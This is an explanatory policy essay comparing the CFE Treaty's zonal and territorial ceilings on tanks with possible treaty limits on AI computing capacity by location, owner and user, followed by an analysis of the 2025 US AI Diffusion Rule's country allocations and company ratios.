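# Limits on where AI computing capacity is located: country and regional ceilings compared with caps on owners and users

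## Ceilings by place in the CFE Treaty and the units of AI computing capacity

A treaty to limit the development of artificial intelligence could set a ceiling on computing capacity, the rate at which installed AI chips can calculate. It could also set sub-ceilings, which limit how much of that total may be located in any one country or region. No AI treaty contains a sub-ceiling, but the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) set a precedent by limiting how much military equipment, such as tanks and artillery, could be located in different parts of the continent.

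An army generally owns the tanks it uses, and a tank has to be near the place where it fights. But a company in one country can own chips in a second country and rent them to a customer in a third, who uses them remotely. Limits by place, by owner and by user can therefore give three different counts of the same chips, which complicates the comparison with tanks.

### The 1990 treaty: zones inside a total

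Sixteen members of NATO and six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. It entered into force two years later. The signatories wanted to remove the capability for surprise attacks and large-scale offensives in Europe. The treaty covered the area from the Atlantic Ocean to the Ural Mountains, so tanks in Siberia or Texas did not count toward its limits.

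The treaty limited five categories of equipment. Under the official text in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), each of the two groups of states could have up to 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. These limits were the same for both groups, regardless of how much each had held before.

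The negotiators also set limits by zone within these totals, but only for the three kinds of ground equipment, because aircraft can cross the continent in hours. Three of the zones were nested around the old front line in Germany. A fourth, the flanks, covered the northern and southern edges of the treaty area. The table gives the limits for tanks in active units, excluding those in designated storage sites.

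| Area | Active tanks allowed per group |
|---|---|
| Whole treaty area | 16,500 |
| Everything except the flanks | 11,800 |
| The same area without Spain, Portugal and the Moscow and Volga-Ural military districts | 10,300 |
| Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Germany, Hungary, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland | 7,500 |
| Flanks (among others Norway, Greece, Bulgaria, Romania, part of Turkey and four Soviet military districts) | 4,700 |

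A tank in Germany counted against the limit for the innermost zone and the limit for each larger zone around it. If a group filled the innermost zone with 7,500 active tanks, it could put 2,800 more in the next zone, 1,500 in the zone beyond that and 4,700 on the flanks, for the total of 16,500. A group could use any room left in the innermost zone to place more tanks in the next zone out. It could not use room left in an outer zone to exceed an inner limit, which prevented equipment from building up at the front.

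These zonal limits applied to each group as a whole, so a Soviet tank in Poland counted the same as a Polish one. The members of each group decided among themselves how many each could hold. The treaty also capped each state's holdings at 13,300 tanks in the treaty area, regardless of where in that area the tanks were. This was about a third of the 40,000 allowed to both groups together.

Counting was relatively simple because the unit was a physical object. A tracked armoured vehicle counted as a battle tank if it weighed at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and carried a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could rotate 360 degrees. Each tank counted as one, regardless of age. Tanks in storage counted towards the overall total, and a state had to give 42 days' notice before taking out more than a small number. The treaty exempted equipment that was still being manufactured, used only for research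 and development, or awaiting export.

### The 1999 adaptation: national and territorial ceilings

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, which made the treaty's totals for two opposing groups meaningless. In November 1999, thirty states signed an agreement to rebuild the treaty around individual countries. The White House (1999) described the old bloc-to-bloc structure as obsolete. Under the agreement, each state accepted a national ceiling, and those with territory in the treaty area also accepted a territorial ceiling.

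A national ceiling limits what one state holds anywhere in the treaty area. A territorial ceiling limits all equipment in one country, including that of foreign forces. Suppose country A holds 100 tanks, 30 of them in country B, and B has 50 tanks of its own at home. Country A then moves 20 more of its tanks to B.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| National count, before and after the move | 100 | 50 |
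| Territorial count before the move | 70 | 80 |
| Territorial count after the move | 50 | 100 |

If B has a territorial ceiling of 90, the move breaches it, even though neither country has acquired any tanks. If A has a national ceiling of 100, it stays within that ceiling throughout. The territorial ceiling restrains a build-up in one place, whereas the national ceiling applies to a build-up by one holder.

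The actual ceilings, which stand in protocols to the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), show how differently the two limits could fall on a state. (The OSCE is the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the framework within which the states negotiated.)

| State | National ceiling, tanks | Territorial ceiling, tanks |
|---|---|---|
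| Germany | 3,444 | 4,704 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 143 |
| Poland | 1,730 | 1,730 |
| Russia | 6,350 | 6,350 |
| United States | 1,812 | none |

Germany could reach its national ceiling for tanks and still host 1,260 foreign ones. Luxembourg could own none but could host 143. Poland's national and territorial ceilings were equal, so apart from temporary deployments it could host foreign tanks only by holding fewer of its own. The United States has no land in the treaty area, so it had a national ceiling but no territorial one. Across all thirty states, the territorial ceilings for tanks add up to 36,217 and the national ceilings to 35,574, a difference of only 643, so states had very little slack in where they could put the tanks they were allowed to own.

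Russia and Ukraine also had limits on part of their own territory. Russia could keep no more than 1,300 of its 6,350 tanks in a northern and a southern region that the agreement defined by military district. Ukraine could keep no more than 400 of its 4,080 tanks in the Odessa region.

States could change their ceilings within limits. A state could raise its territorial ceiling if one or more other states lowered theirs by the same amount, with at least 90 days' notice. Unless all the other states consented, it could raise its tank ceiling in any five-year period only by the greater of 40 tanks or 20 per cent, up to a maximum of 150 tanks. For exercises and temporary deployments, a host could exceed its ceiling by up to 153 tanks, and some hosts could exceed theirs by up to 459 in exceptional circumstances. If a temporary deployment exceeded the ceiling by more than 153 tanks, the parties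 had to meet within seven days to hear an explanation. Foreign equipment also needed the host's consent.

The territorial ceiling can be applied directly to AI, as a limit on all the chips in a country, whoever owns them. The national ceiling resembles an owner cap, which limits the computing capacity that one company or state owns, but the national ceiling applied only inside the treaty area. European negotiators could accept that because a tank in Texas takes weeks to reach Germany. Someone in Germany can use a chip in Texas at once, so an owner cap has to apply wherever the chips are.

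### The treaty's present status

The 1999 agreement never entered into force. NATO members made their ratification conditional on the withdrawal of Russian forces from Georgia and Moldova, and the date of entry into force is still blank in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, the record that the Netherlands keeps as depositary. Thirty governments therefore negotiated the paired national and territorial ceilings in detail but never applied them. States did carry out the 1990 treaty, which used group totals and zones.

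Russia stopped implementing the 1990 treaty in 2007. On 9 June 2023 it gave notice of withdrawal, which took effect on 7 November (Dutch Treaty Database, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*). The United States suspended its obligations from 7 December (Sullivan 2023, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*). The other NATO parties also suspended the treaty, on various dates. Belarus suspended it in full in June 2024, and Kazakhstan gave notice of its suspension in December 2025 (Dutch Treaty Database).

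France and Germany both told the depositary that they had chosen suspension, a weaker step than withdrawal, to keep a return possible. They also explained why the limits did not survive Russia's departure. France pointed out that Russia had a large share of the equipment and that its territory formed a significant part of the treaty area. Germany argued that the remaining obligations had become largely unilateral. According to a statement reported by the Arms Control Association, the US State Department expected suspension to lift restrictions on planning, deployments and exercises, which suggests that American officials still regarded the limits as a real constraint.

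### AI chips, data centres and rental

AI chips are processors that perform very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Many are graphics processing units, which were first developed for computer graphics. The American company Nvidia is the leading supplier. Operators install thousands of the chips in data centres, buildings with the electricity supply, cooling and internal network that the chips need. A data centre's host country is the country where it is located.

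The chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. In training, developers feed a model large amounts of data and gradually adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, and the chips have to exchange results constantly. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests. Each request needs only a small part of a data centre, so an operator can divide the work among many sites. The same chips can often do both, and a ceiling on installed capacity restricts both.

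Much of this capacity is for rent. A cloud provider owns or leases the chips and keeps them running, while the customer uses them remotely, sending data and programs over a network and receiving the results. If the two countries in the earlier example had chips instead of tanks, a third country could rent every chip in B without changing either the national or the territorial count.

### Units of computing capacity

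Counting chips, as the CFE parties counted tanks, would be a poor way to measure computing capacity because chips improve quickly. Nvidia's B200, for example, performs about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations a second as the earlier H100. Under a ceiling on the number of chips, an owner could more than double its capacity by replacing each H100 with a B200. A usable limit therefore has to weight each chip by its performance.

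The basic unit of computing is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers stored with a decimal point. A total in FLOP measures the size of a training run, and a rate in FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or data centre.

Because the rates are so large, analysts often express capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (numbers stored with 16 binary digits). A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

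US export controls use a different measure, total processing performance or TPP. To find it, one takes the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second and multiplies it by the bit length of the numbers. If a chip can perform the calculation at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. For the H100 at 16 bits:

989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800 TPP.

The H100 runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so multiplying its speed by the bit length gives nearly the same result for both. This keeps a chip from appearing twice as powerful merely because it works with shorter numbers.

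Now take a hypothetical country with a ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents. In the export-control measure this is about 1.58 billion TPP. As a rate it is 9.89 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Chips in a training run do not reach their full speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another. If they average 40 per cent of it and the run lasts 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, its size is:

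9.89 × 10¹⁹ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

European Union legislators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The hypothetical country could reach that figure in about three days. With a tenth of the chips and the same efficiency, the 90-day run would take 900 days. A ceiling on capacity therefore limits how fast a country can complete a training run, but not how large the run can be if the developer is able to wait.

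H100-equivalents and TPP measure only arithmetic performance. How quickly a chip can run a large model often depends on how fast it reads its memory, and how well chips can train one together depends partly on the links between them. Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore differ in what they can do with them. The CFE parties counted stored tanks towards the overall totals, but a limit on installed capacity leaves out a chip until someone connects it, so a country could build up a reserve of chips in warehouses.

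### How capacity is divided among countries

Parties to the CFE Treaty declared their holdings to one another. No government has to make a comparable declaration about AI chips, so estimates of where computing capacity is located depend on what companies and public bodies disclose and what researchers can infer.

Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assembled a dataset of about 500 large AI computing systems, which also underlies the figures of the research organisation Epoch AI. In early 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance in the dataset, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries together about 10 per cent. Companies' share of the total rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025. Tanks under the CFE Treaty were always held by states, whereas AI chips are usually held by firms, whose home country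 may not be the country that hosts the chips.

The percentages describe a dataset that covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Even if it covers 20 per cent, the American systems in it make up 15 per cent of world capacity and the Chinese systems 3 per cent, and the remaining 80 per cent is not counted. The American lead is probably real, given its size in the sample, but the exact shares could be quite inaccurate, particularly if owners in some countries disclose less than others. The figures also date from early 2025, and construction has continued rapidly since. Negotiators could use such figures to decide which countries need to take part in the talks, but to set a ceiling for each country they would first need declarations like those the CFE parties exchanged.

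## What a limit by place is for, and which purposes carry over

### Warning time in Europe

An army that plans to invade a neighbour first needs a large force near the border. Bringing up tanks, artillery, fuel and ammunition takes days or weeks, and the other side can watch much of the movement from satellites and aircraft. If a treaty keeps most of the tanks far from the front, the attacker has to move them forward before attacking, which gives the defender time to mobilise. Koulik and Kokoski (1991), in *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, gave this as the reason for the treaty's zones. The zones made an attack on short warning less likely by keeping each alliance from concentrating equipment near the border between them.

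The rules for stored tanks followed the same logic. Under the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, each storage site had to have a fence at least 1.5 metres high with no more than three gates, and the owner had to give the other parties the site's coordinates. The 42 days' notice for taking tanks out had to include their number, destination and intended use. A group could also have no more than 550 of its 3,500 permitted stored tanks out at one time, and generally had to return them within another 42 days. A government preparing for war could have ignored these rules, but removing tanks without notice would have warned the other parties.

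The argument depends on the fact that ground forces have to be in a particular place to do harm, take time to get there, and are visible to other states on the way.

### Why aircraft had no zones

The negotiators applied this reasoning only to ground equipment, as the zonal limits in the UK Foreign Office text show. Combat aircraft and attack helicopters counted only towards each group's total and the limit for a single state, which was 5,150 aircraft and 1,500 helicopters across the treaty area.

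The states kept this division in 1999. In the OSCE text, national ceilings apply to all five categories, but territorial ceilings apply only to the three kinds of ground equipment. A host could therefore have accepted any number of foreign aircraft without breaching its territorial ceiling, though each aircraft would still have counted against its owner's national ceiling.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, a history of the negotiations, attributes the exemption to the "mobility and range" of aircraft and helicopters. Keeping a fighter-bomber far from the front would have given little extra warning.

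Installed AI chips have little mobility but enormous range. Mobility is how quickly an owner can move a thing, and range is how far away it can have an effect. By comparison, on the scale of a continent, a tank has little of either and an aircraft has both. To move thousands of chips, the operator needs another building with enough electricity and cooling and a good network connection. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) names power, cooling, network delay and reliability as constraints on moving computing capacity. But a customer on another continent can use the chips where they are.

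Whether a chip is more like a tank or an aircraft therefore depends on the limit's purpose. If the aim is to keep a capability at a distance, a chip is like an aircraft, but a more extreme case because it doesn't have to travel to its target. If the concern is the building, its electricity supply or who could enter it, a chip is more like a tank, and harder to move.

### Location, ownership, use and legal reach

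For most tanks in Europe, one state was both owner and user, and its law governed the crew. The tank stood on that state's territory or an ally's. The 1999 agreement separated location from ownership, but nobody needed a separate count by user. A chip's owner, user, location and governing law can all involve different countries. The table compares a tank that country A stations in country B with a chip that a company from A owns in B and rents to a customer in C.

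| | Tank | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| Location | B | B |
| Ownership | A | A |
| Use | A | C |
| Legal reach | mainly A | A, B and possibly C |

Legal reach here means which governments can compel the owner, operator or user to do something, such as hand over records or stop a computing job.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu draw a related distinction between three levels of "compute sovereignty", a term that governments and companies use for a country's control over the AI computing it depends on. The levels are how much capacity is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. They examined nine cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the world market and found that the countries that appear to have sovereignty differ by level. The first two levels correspond to location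 and ownership. The third bears on legal reach, because a supplier's home government may restrict where the chips go. None of the levels covers who uses the computing, which matters less for a study of national infrastructure than for a treaty that limits what each party can do.

Legal reach is the hardest of the four to count. Under international law, a state can claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its nationals abroad, including companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses the second principle to estimate how often a foreign government might have authority over a data centre through the company that runs it. It covers 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, using public information up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent of the total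 by investment value, a rough proxy for computing capacity. For projects with reported AI uses, the American share by value was 56 per cent. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the total value, so the true American share may be higher.

They also cite an estimate by Synergy Research Group that the United States hosts 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity. If American companies run 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent, American law has some claim on:

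54 + (0.48 × 46) ≈ 76 per cent of the total.

This is only an illustration, since it combines an estimate of capacity with a share of investment that includes unbuilt projects. But it shows how much a count by location could understate one government's reach.

The claims also overlap. A data centre in France with an American operator is subject to both French and American law, so shares based on legal reach can add up to more than 100 per cent. Under a ceiling on each country's share, some chips would count twice. A legal claim also does not amount to control, which, as Richardson and colleagues point out, depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between governments.

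Some legislators already treat location and ownership as separate requirements. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* describes four tiers in the European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act, which set different standards for European ownership and for localisation depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is.

### What each purpose depends on

Governments could have at least seven reasons to limit computing capacity by place. Only some of them depend mainly on where the chips are.

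| Purpose | Depends mainly on | Also depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of a breakout | use | location, for new construction |
| Denying use to a rival | use | legal reach over the provider |
| Preventing seizure by a host | location | ownership |
| Reducing exposure to attack | location | use, for who loses service |
| Making inspection easier | location | legal reach, for records |
| Sharing power supply fairly | location | |
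| Sharing benefits fairly | use | ownership |

**Warning of a breakout.** The closest equivalent to a surprise attack would be a breakout, in which a party stops complying and starts a prohibited training run. A low ceiling would make the run take longer, so a party that wanted to finish sooner would need more capacity. If it built more data centres at home, others might notice, but if it rented capacity in another country, the ceiling at home would give no warning. The CFE's nested zones also have no equivalent for chips, because there is no front line from which to measure a chip's distance.

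A chip can also switch to prohibited work without moving, in the same rack where it did permitted work the day before. A tank had to travel before it became an immediate threat, and that movement gave warning. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To detect a switch, monitors would need information about how the chips are being used.

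That information would have to arrive in time. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a certain size and allow monitoring of them. He regards this as weaker than a cap on capability but still useful, because both sides could continue development with less fear of surprise. If monitors discovered a prohibited run only after the developer had trained and copied the model, the information would come too late to serve as a warning. A limit by place can therefore provide warning of a hardware build-up, but warning of a training run depends on tracking how computing capacity is used, including abroad.

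One purpose of a limit by place is to deny a rival the use of AI computing capacity. A ceiling on the rival's territory, or a ban on exporting chips to it, limits what the rival can install at home but does not stop it from renting capacity elsewhere. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents, which found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. The tenders don't show that any rentals were completed, but they do show that buyers saw remote access as a substitute for having the chips.

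Computing capacity rented abroad is less secure than capacity at home, because a foreign provider, or a government with authority over it, can cut off a customer, whereas a country can generally keep using chips on its own territory. A limit by place therefore reduces the capacity that a rival could rely on in a crisis, even if the rival rents a great deal in normal times. Limiting the rival's everyday use would require a user cap, which limits how much capacity one company or state can use, whether owned or rented, wherever the chips are.

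**Preventing seizure by a host.** Location matters most for this purpose, because the host country's police and army can reach the data center. Suppose a country owns 10,000 H100-equivalents and hosts another 90,000 that belong to foreign companies. It would comply with an owner cap of 20,000. But if it seized the foreign chips and could operate them, it would have 100,000, ten times what it had before. A territorial ceiling of 40,000 would have limited the increase to four times. This purpose carries over well from tanks to chips, and is arguably more important for chips, because a foreign army guards its own tanks, while a cloud company has no troops to guard its chips.

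**Reducing exposure to attack.** An attacker with missiles or saboteurs has to reach the buildings or their power supply, so the danger depends on where the buildings are and hardly at all on who owns them. In a region at risk of war, a regional sub-ceiling would limit how much of the world's capacity a single conflict could destroy. A country ceiling is a crude tool for this because it allows an operator to put all its capacity on one site, and it treats a site near a hostile border the same as one far inland. It also does little against attacks over a network, which can come from anywhere.

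**Making inspection easier.** Inspectors have to visit a particular place and need the consent of its government. Under a territorial ceiling, they can check the total by adding up the capacity of the declared sites in one country, without tracing a company's holdings around the world. The CFE rules on fences, gates and coordinates carry over fairly directly to a declared data centre with a known number of chips. However, a ceiling does not reduce the number of sites, and 50,000 chips are much easier to check in two buildings than in two hundred.

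Inspectors who want to know how the chips have been used also need the operator's records. Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators could keep such records and check AI companies' commitments on computing use. The operator's home government may be more able to require this than the host government, so inspection depends on legal authority over the operator as well as on the chips' location.

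**Sharing power supply and benefits fairly.** These two goals support different kinds of limit. Electricity is a local matter because a data centre takes power from the host country's grid even if every user is abroad. Hawkins and colleagues write that governments that attract data centres gain a more secure supply of computing in exchange for greater use of energy, water and land. A territorial ceiling could protect a country with a weak grid, although the country could also refuse building permits without a treaty.

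The benefits depend more on who can use the capacity and who receives the income. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of public cloud capacity that sorts countries into three groups. The "Compute North" has enough capacity to develop AI, the "Compute South" has capacity suited mainly to running finished models, and the "Compute Desert" has no meaningful capacity. A ceiling on the Compute North would not by itself bring data centres to the Compute Desert, where poor electricity supply or network connections may be keeping them away. If a foreign company built there and rented everything to foreign customers, the host country would supply the power but have little use of the chips. A treaty that aimed to share the benefits would do better to guarantee poorer countries a minimum amount of computing time, wherever the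 chips are.

### The objection to counting and capping

All seven purposes assume that a treaty can usefully count and cap computing capacity. Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence research organisation, reject that assumption. They call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons, because AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email or help design a protein, and an inspector would find the same inventory in each case. In their view, states compete over chip-hours, trained models, engineers and electricity, and "none of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings". They also expect China to cheat, and recommend that the United States and its allies use their own controls to deny it chips and cloud access. In a note at the end, they say that Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely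 wrote the section containing the category-error argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.

Lamberth and Scharre had already compared AI with general-purpose technologies in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, writing that it is more like electricity than like submarines or blinding lasers, and that many states would have to agree to any limit. But their conclusion was milder, as they thought a complete ban on military AI unworkable but some narrower limits feasible. They named restrictions on computing hardware as one possible way to verify those limits.

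The usual reply is that data centres, unlike software, are large physical objects. Daley points out that a training cluster contains thousands of advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain, draws a great deal of power, and needs cooling and networking. Outsiders can see the buildings and their power sources, and an agreement could oblige operators to produce logs of how the chips have been used. Daley does not claim that this settles the matter, because more efficient algorithms can produce a stronger model with the same computing, and a finished model can gain some new abilities from more computing when it answers, without further training. He treats training computation as a warning indicator that negotiators would have to revise.

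The reply is convincing for installed hardware. Inspectors can count chips, even though the count doesn't show whether the chips are designing proteins or writing malicious software. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want strict controls on physical hardware, including chips already sold, and officials could not enforce those without knowing roughly where the chips are. But export controls, unlike treaty inspections, do not need the rival's consent. Dodge and Hochberg's distrust of China is therefore a stronger argument against a treaty than the claim that nobody can count the relevant things.

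Because AI is general-purpose, a ceiling on computing capacity does restrict civilian users such as hospitals and banks, which limits on tanks did not affect. Negotiators could try to exempt civilian chips, and the dispute over aircraft is a useful precedent. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, NATO wanted to count every aircraft that could deliver munitions. The Warsaw Pact states wanted to classify aircraft by mission, which would have excluded defensive interceptors and combat aircraft used for training. The Soviet Union had also transferred 500 land-based aircraft to its navy and argued that the treaty did not cover them. NATO saw such exclusions as a way to keep combat aircraft outside the limits, since new markings on a fighter did not change what it could do. The two sides eventually dealt with the naval aircraft in a separate political declaration that allowed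 each group 430.

An exemption for civilian chips would create a much larger loophole. Reassigning an aircraft meant moving it to another unit, but an operator can switch a chip from medical research to a prohibited training run by loading different software. A cap on all chips would avoid this problem but would also restrict a great deal of harmless work.

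## Country caps and company ratios in the US AI Diffusion Rule of 2025

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the United States came closer to territorial ceilings on AI chips than any other government has. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued a regulation known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It set computing capacity quotas for most countries and limited how far American cloud companies could spread their own chips abroad.

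This was a unilateral export rule. The countries with quotas had not agreed to them, and their governments had no duties under the rule unless they chose to sign an agreement with Washington. The United States could act alone because American law applied to advanced chips made anywhere with certain American technology or software. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence for every export of such a chip to any country, unless one of several exceptions applied.

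### Three tiers of countries

The rule divided the world into three groups, which most commentators call tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies there could generally buy as many chips as they wanted without a licence, once they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The bottom tier was Macau and some twenty countries under American arms embargoes. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among them. The existing near-ban on advanced chips stayed in place for this tier.

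Every other country was in the middle tier. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, notes how mixed this group was, with India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland alongside Yemen. Poland and the Baltic states were also in it, despite their close military ties to Washington. The rule's list put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle tier and the other ten in the top one.

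Even the simplest part of the rule combined a limit by place with a test of ownership, because a buyer's tier depended on its owner as well as its location. A company in Germany could not use the German exception if its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) had its headquarters in China.

### The cap on a middle-tier country

Each middle-tier country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Dividing by the H100's 15,800 TPP gives:

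790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100-equivalents.

The bureau would normally approve licences until a country reached this figure and refuse them afterwards. If the country's government gave the US government satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips, the allocation could rise to up to double, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Only chips above a performance threshold counted, much as the CFE Treaty counted only tanks of at least 16.5 tonnes. The usual threshold was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, about three-tenths of an H100's, with a lower threshold for chips with high performance for their area. Chips in a factory or warehouse did not count if the exporter shipped them under a special exception for manufacturing and storage. The CFE Treaty similarly exempted tanks still in production or awaiting export. A chip stopped counting if it broke or if its owner moved or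 resold it.

Most of the routes for bringing a large number of chips into a country did not count towards its allocation, so the allocation was not a strict territorial ceiling. The table lists these routes, with TPP converted to H100-equivalents.

| Route into one middle-tier country | Limit | Counts towards the country's allocation? |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | about 1,700 per buyer per year | no |
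| Ordinary licences | about 50,000 for all buyers together, or 100,000 with an agreement | yes |
| Companies with national authorisation | rising to about 320,000 per company in 2027 | no |
| Companies with universal authorisation | 7 per cent of the company's own worldwide capacity | no |

The small-order exception was for buyers such as universities and hospitals. In its summary of the rule, the White House expected the exception to cover the overwhelming majority of chip orders. It avoided the problem of separating civilian from military chips, since officials had to look only at the size of the order. The annual limit applied to each owner across all sellers, and a buyer had to certify that it had not already used up its allowance.

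National authorisation was open to companies from any country outside the bottom tier if they met demanding security standards. Each company's allocation grew from about 40,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of that year and 320,000 in 2027. The bureau chose these figures to keep each company's cluster about 12 months behind the size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. Several authorised companies could operate in the same country, each with its own allocation.

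The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains the separation between country and company allocations using an example company, ABC. While ABC had no authorisation, its licensed chips counted against the host country's allocation. Once ABC was authorised, it got its own allocation in that country and stopped drawing on the national one.

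Now suppose that two companies with national authorisation filled their 2027 allocations in one country, and three American cloud companies, each with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, placed as much there as they could. Other buyers used up the ordinary licences. The country would then host:

(2 × 320,000) + (3 × 70,000) + 50,000 = 900,000 H100-equivalents.

That is 18 times its supposed cap, yet no one would have broken the rule. The American country cap covered only the chips of owners whom the US government had not approved, which makes it closer to a limit on a class of owners in one place. By contrast, Luxembourg's ceiling of 143 tanks in the Adapted CFE Treaty covered every tank in the country apart from temporary deployments.

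The country cap was also a fairly loose limit on training. The rule treated a model as advanced enough to control if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. With 50,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed, as in the earlier example, a developer could reach that figure in about 58 days. This would have required nearly the whole national allocation, which one developer was unlikely to get where many buyers shared it. But the arithmetic suggests that the cap could delay a large training run more easily than prevent one. The rule therefore had separate clauses on training and on the export of finished models.

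### The ratios for approved companies

Companies from top-tier countries could apply for universal authorisation, a single approval to build data centres in any country outside the bottom tier. In return, they accepted limits on where they put their chips. Paragraph 6 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* sets these limits as shares of all the advanced chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries.

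For an American company with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, the limits come to:

| Location | Share of the company's capacity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | at least 50 per cent | at least 500,000 |
| All countries outside the top tier together | at most 25 per cent | at most 250,000 |
| Any one country outside the top tier | at most 7 per cent | at most 70,000 |

To use the full 25 per cent, the company needs at least four middle-tier countries, because three at the maximum of 70,000 each would hold only 210,000, and the other 40,000 could go in the fourth. With half its capacity in the United States and a quarter in the middle tier, it could place the remaining 250,000 in allied countries or in the United States. A Japanese or French company with the same authorisation had to respect the 25 and 7 per cent limits but did not have to keep half of its chips in any particular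 country.

The 7 per cent ratio restricts only the part of one company's capacity that is in Malaysia. It does not limit Malaysia's total, as a territorial ceiling would, or the company's total, as an owner cap would. If ten companies of this size each put 70,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, the country would host 700,000 and all ten would comply. The closest equivalent in the Adapted CFE Treaty is the limit on how many of its tanks Russia could keep in two of its own regions.

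Russia's limits were fixed numbers, though, while the American ones were shares of a total that had no cap. If the company in the example built another 100,000 H100-equivalents in Texas, it could have 77,000 in each middle-tier country instead of 70,000. The ratios controlled where a company put its capacity but not how much it had, which suited a government that wanted American companies to expand. A treaty meant to slow AI development would need to combine any such ratio with a cap on the total, because otherwise each party could raise its limit abroad by building more at home.

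The share of a company's computing capacity located in a country can also change when nothing changes there, a problem that fixed numerical caps avoid. Suppose the company has 70,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia and retires 100,000 old ones in Texas. Its Malaysian share rises from 7 per cent to 7.8. The supplement forbade companies to "transfer or install" more than the permitted share, so the company probably could not have added chips in Malaysia, but it is unclear whether it would have had to remove any.

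The supplement also required an approved company to report to the bureau twice a year, on 1 February and 1 August, on its chips at each facility, including losses and resales. The company had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under the authorisation. If it broke the conditions, it could lose its approved status, in one country or worldwide, and the bureau could refuse it further licences. These duties resemble the CFE rules on declarations and notice, except that companies supplied the information and it went to one government. The bureau could audit the companies' records and facilities.

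### The government's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security said that any advanced chip or model outside the United States was at greater risk of theft or diversion to a hostile country, even in the hands of a trusted ally. But it said that foreign users needed large numbers of chips to get the full benefit of AI, and that American developers might need big data centres abroad to stay ahead. The bureau therefore tried to let chips spread while keeping the largest clusters in places where it considered diversion less likely.

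Earlier experience had also persuaded officials that they needed a general system. In 2023 the United States began to require licences for chips going to the Gulf states and other countries, partly because officials feared that Chinese institutions were using data centres there. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), which is broadly sympathetic to the rule, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, got access to Nvidia chips only after months of talks, in which it gave up its Chinese investments, removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and formed a partnership with Microsoft. Officials liked the result but could not repeat such a negotiation for every country and company. The quotas and authorisations were meant to offer roughly the same bargain to many countries and companies at once.

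In explaining why it chose to control physical location, the bureau wrote that this approach would leave people around the world free to use even the most advanced models through applications and programming interfaces. It aimed to keep the chips and the stored models where American or allied authorities could protect them, and it accepted that many users would be elsewhere. Location matters for this purpose, as it does for the risk of seizure by a host country.

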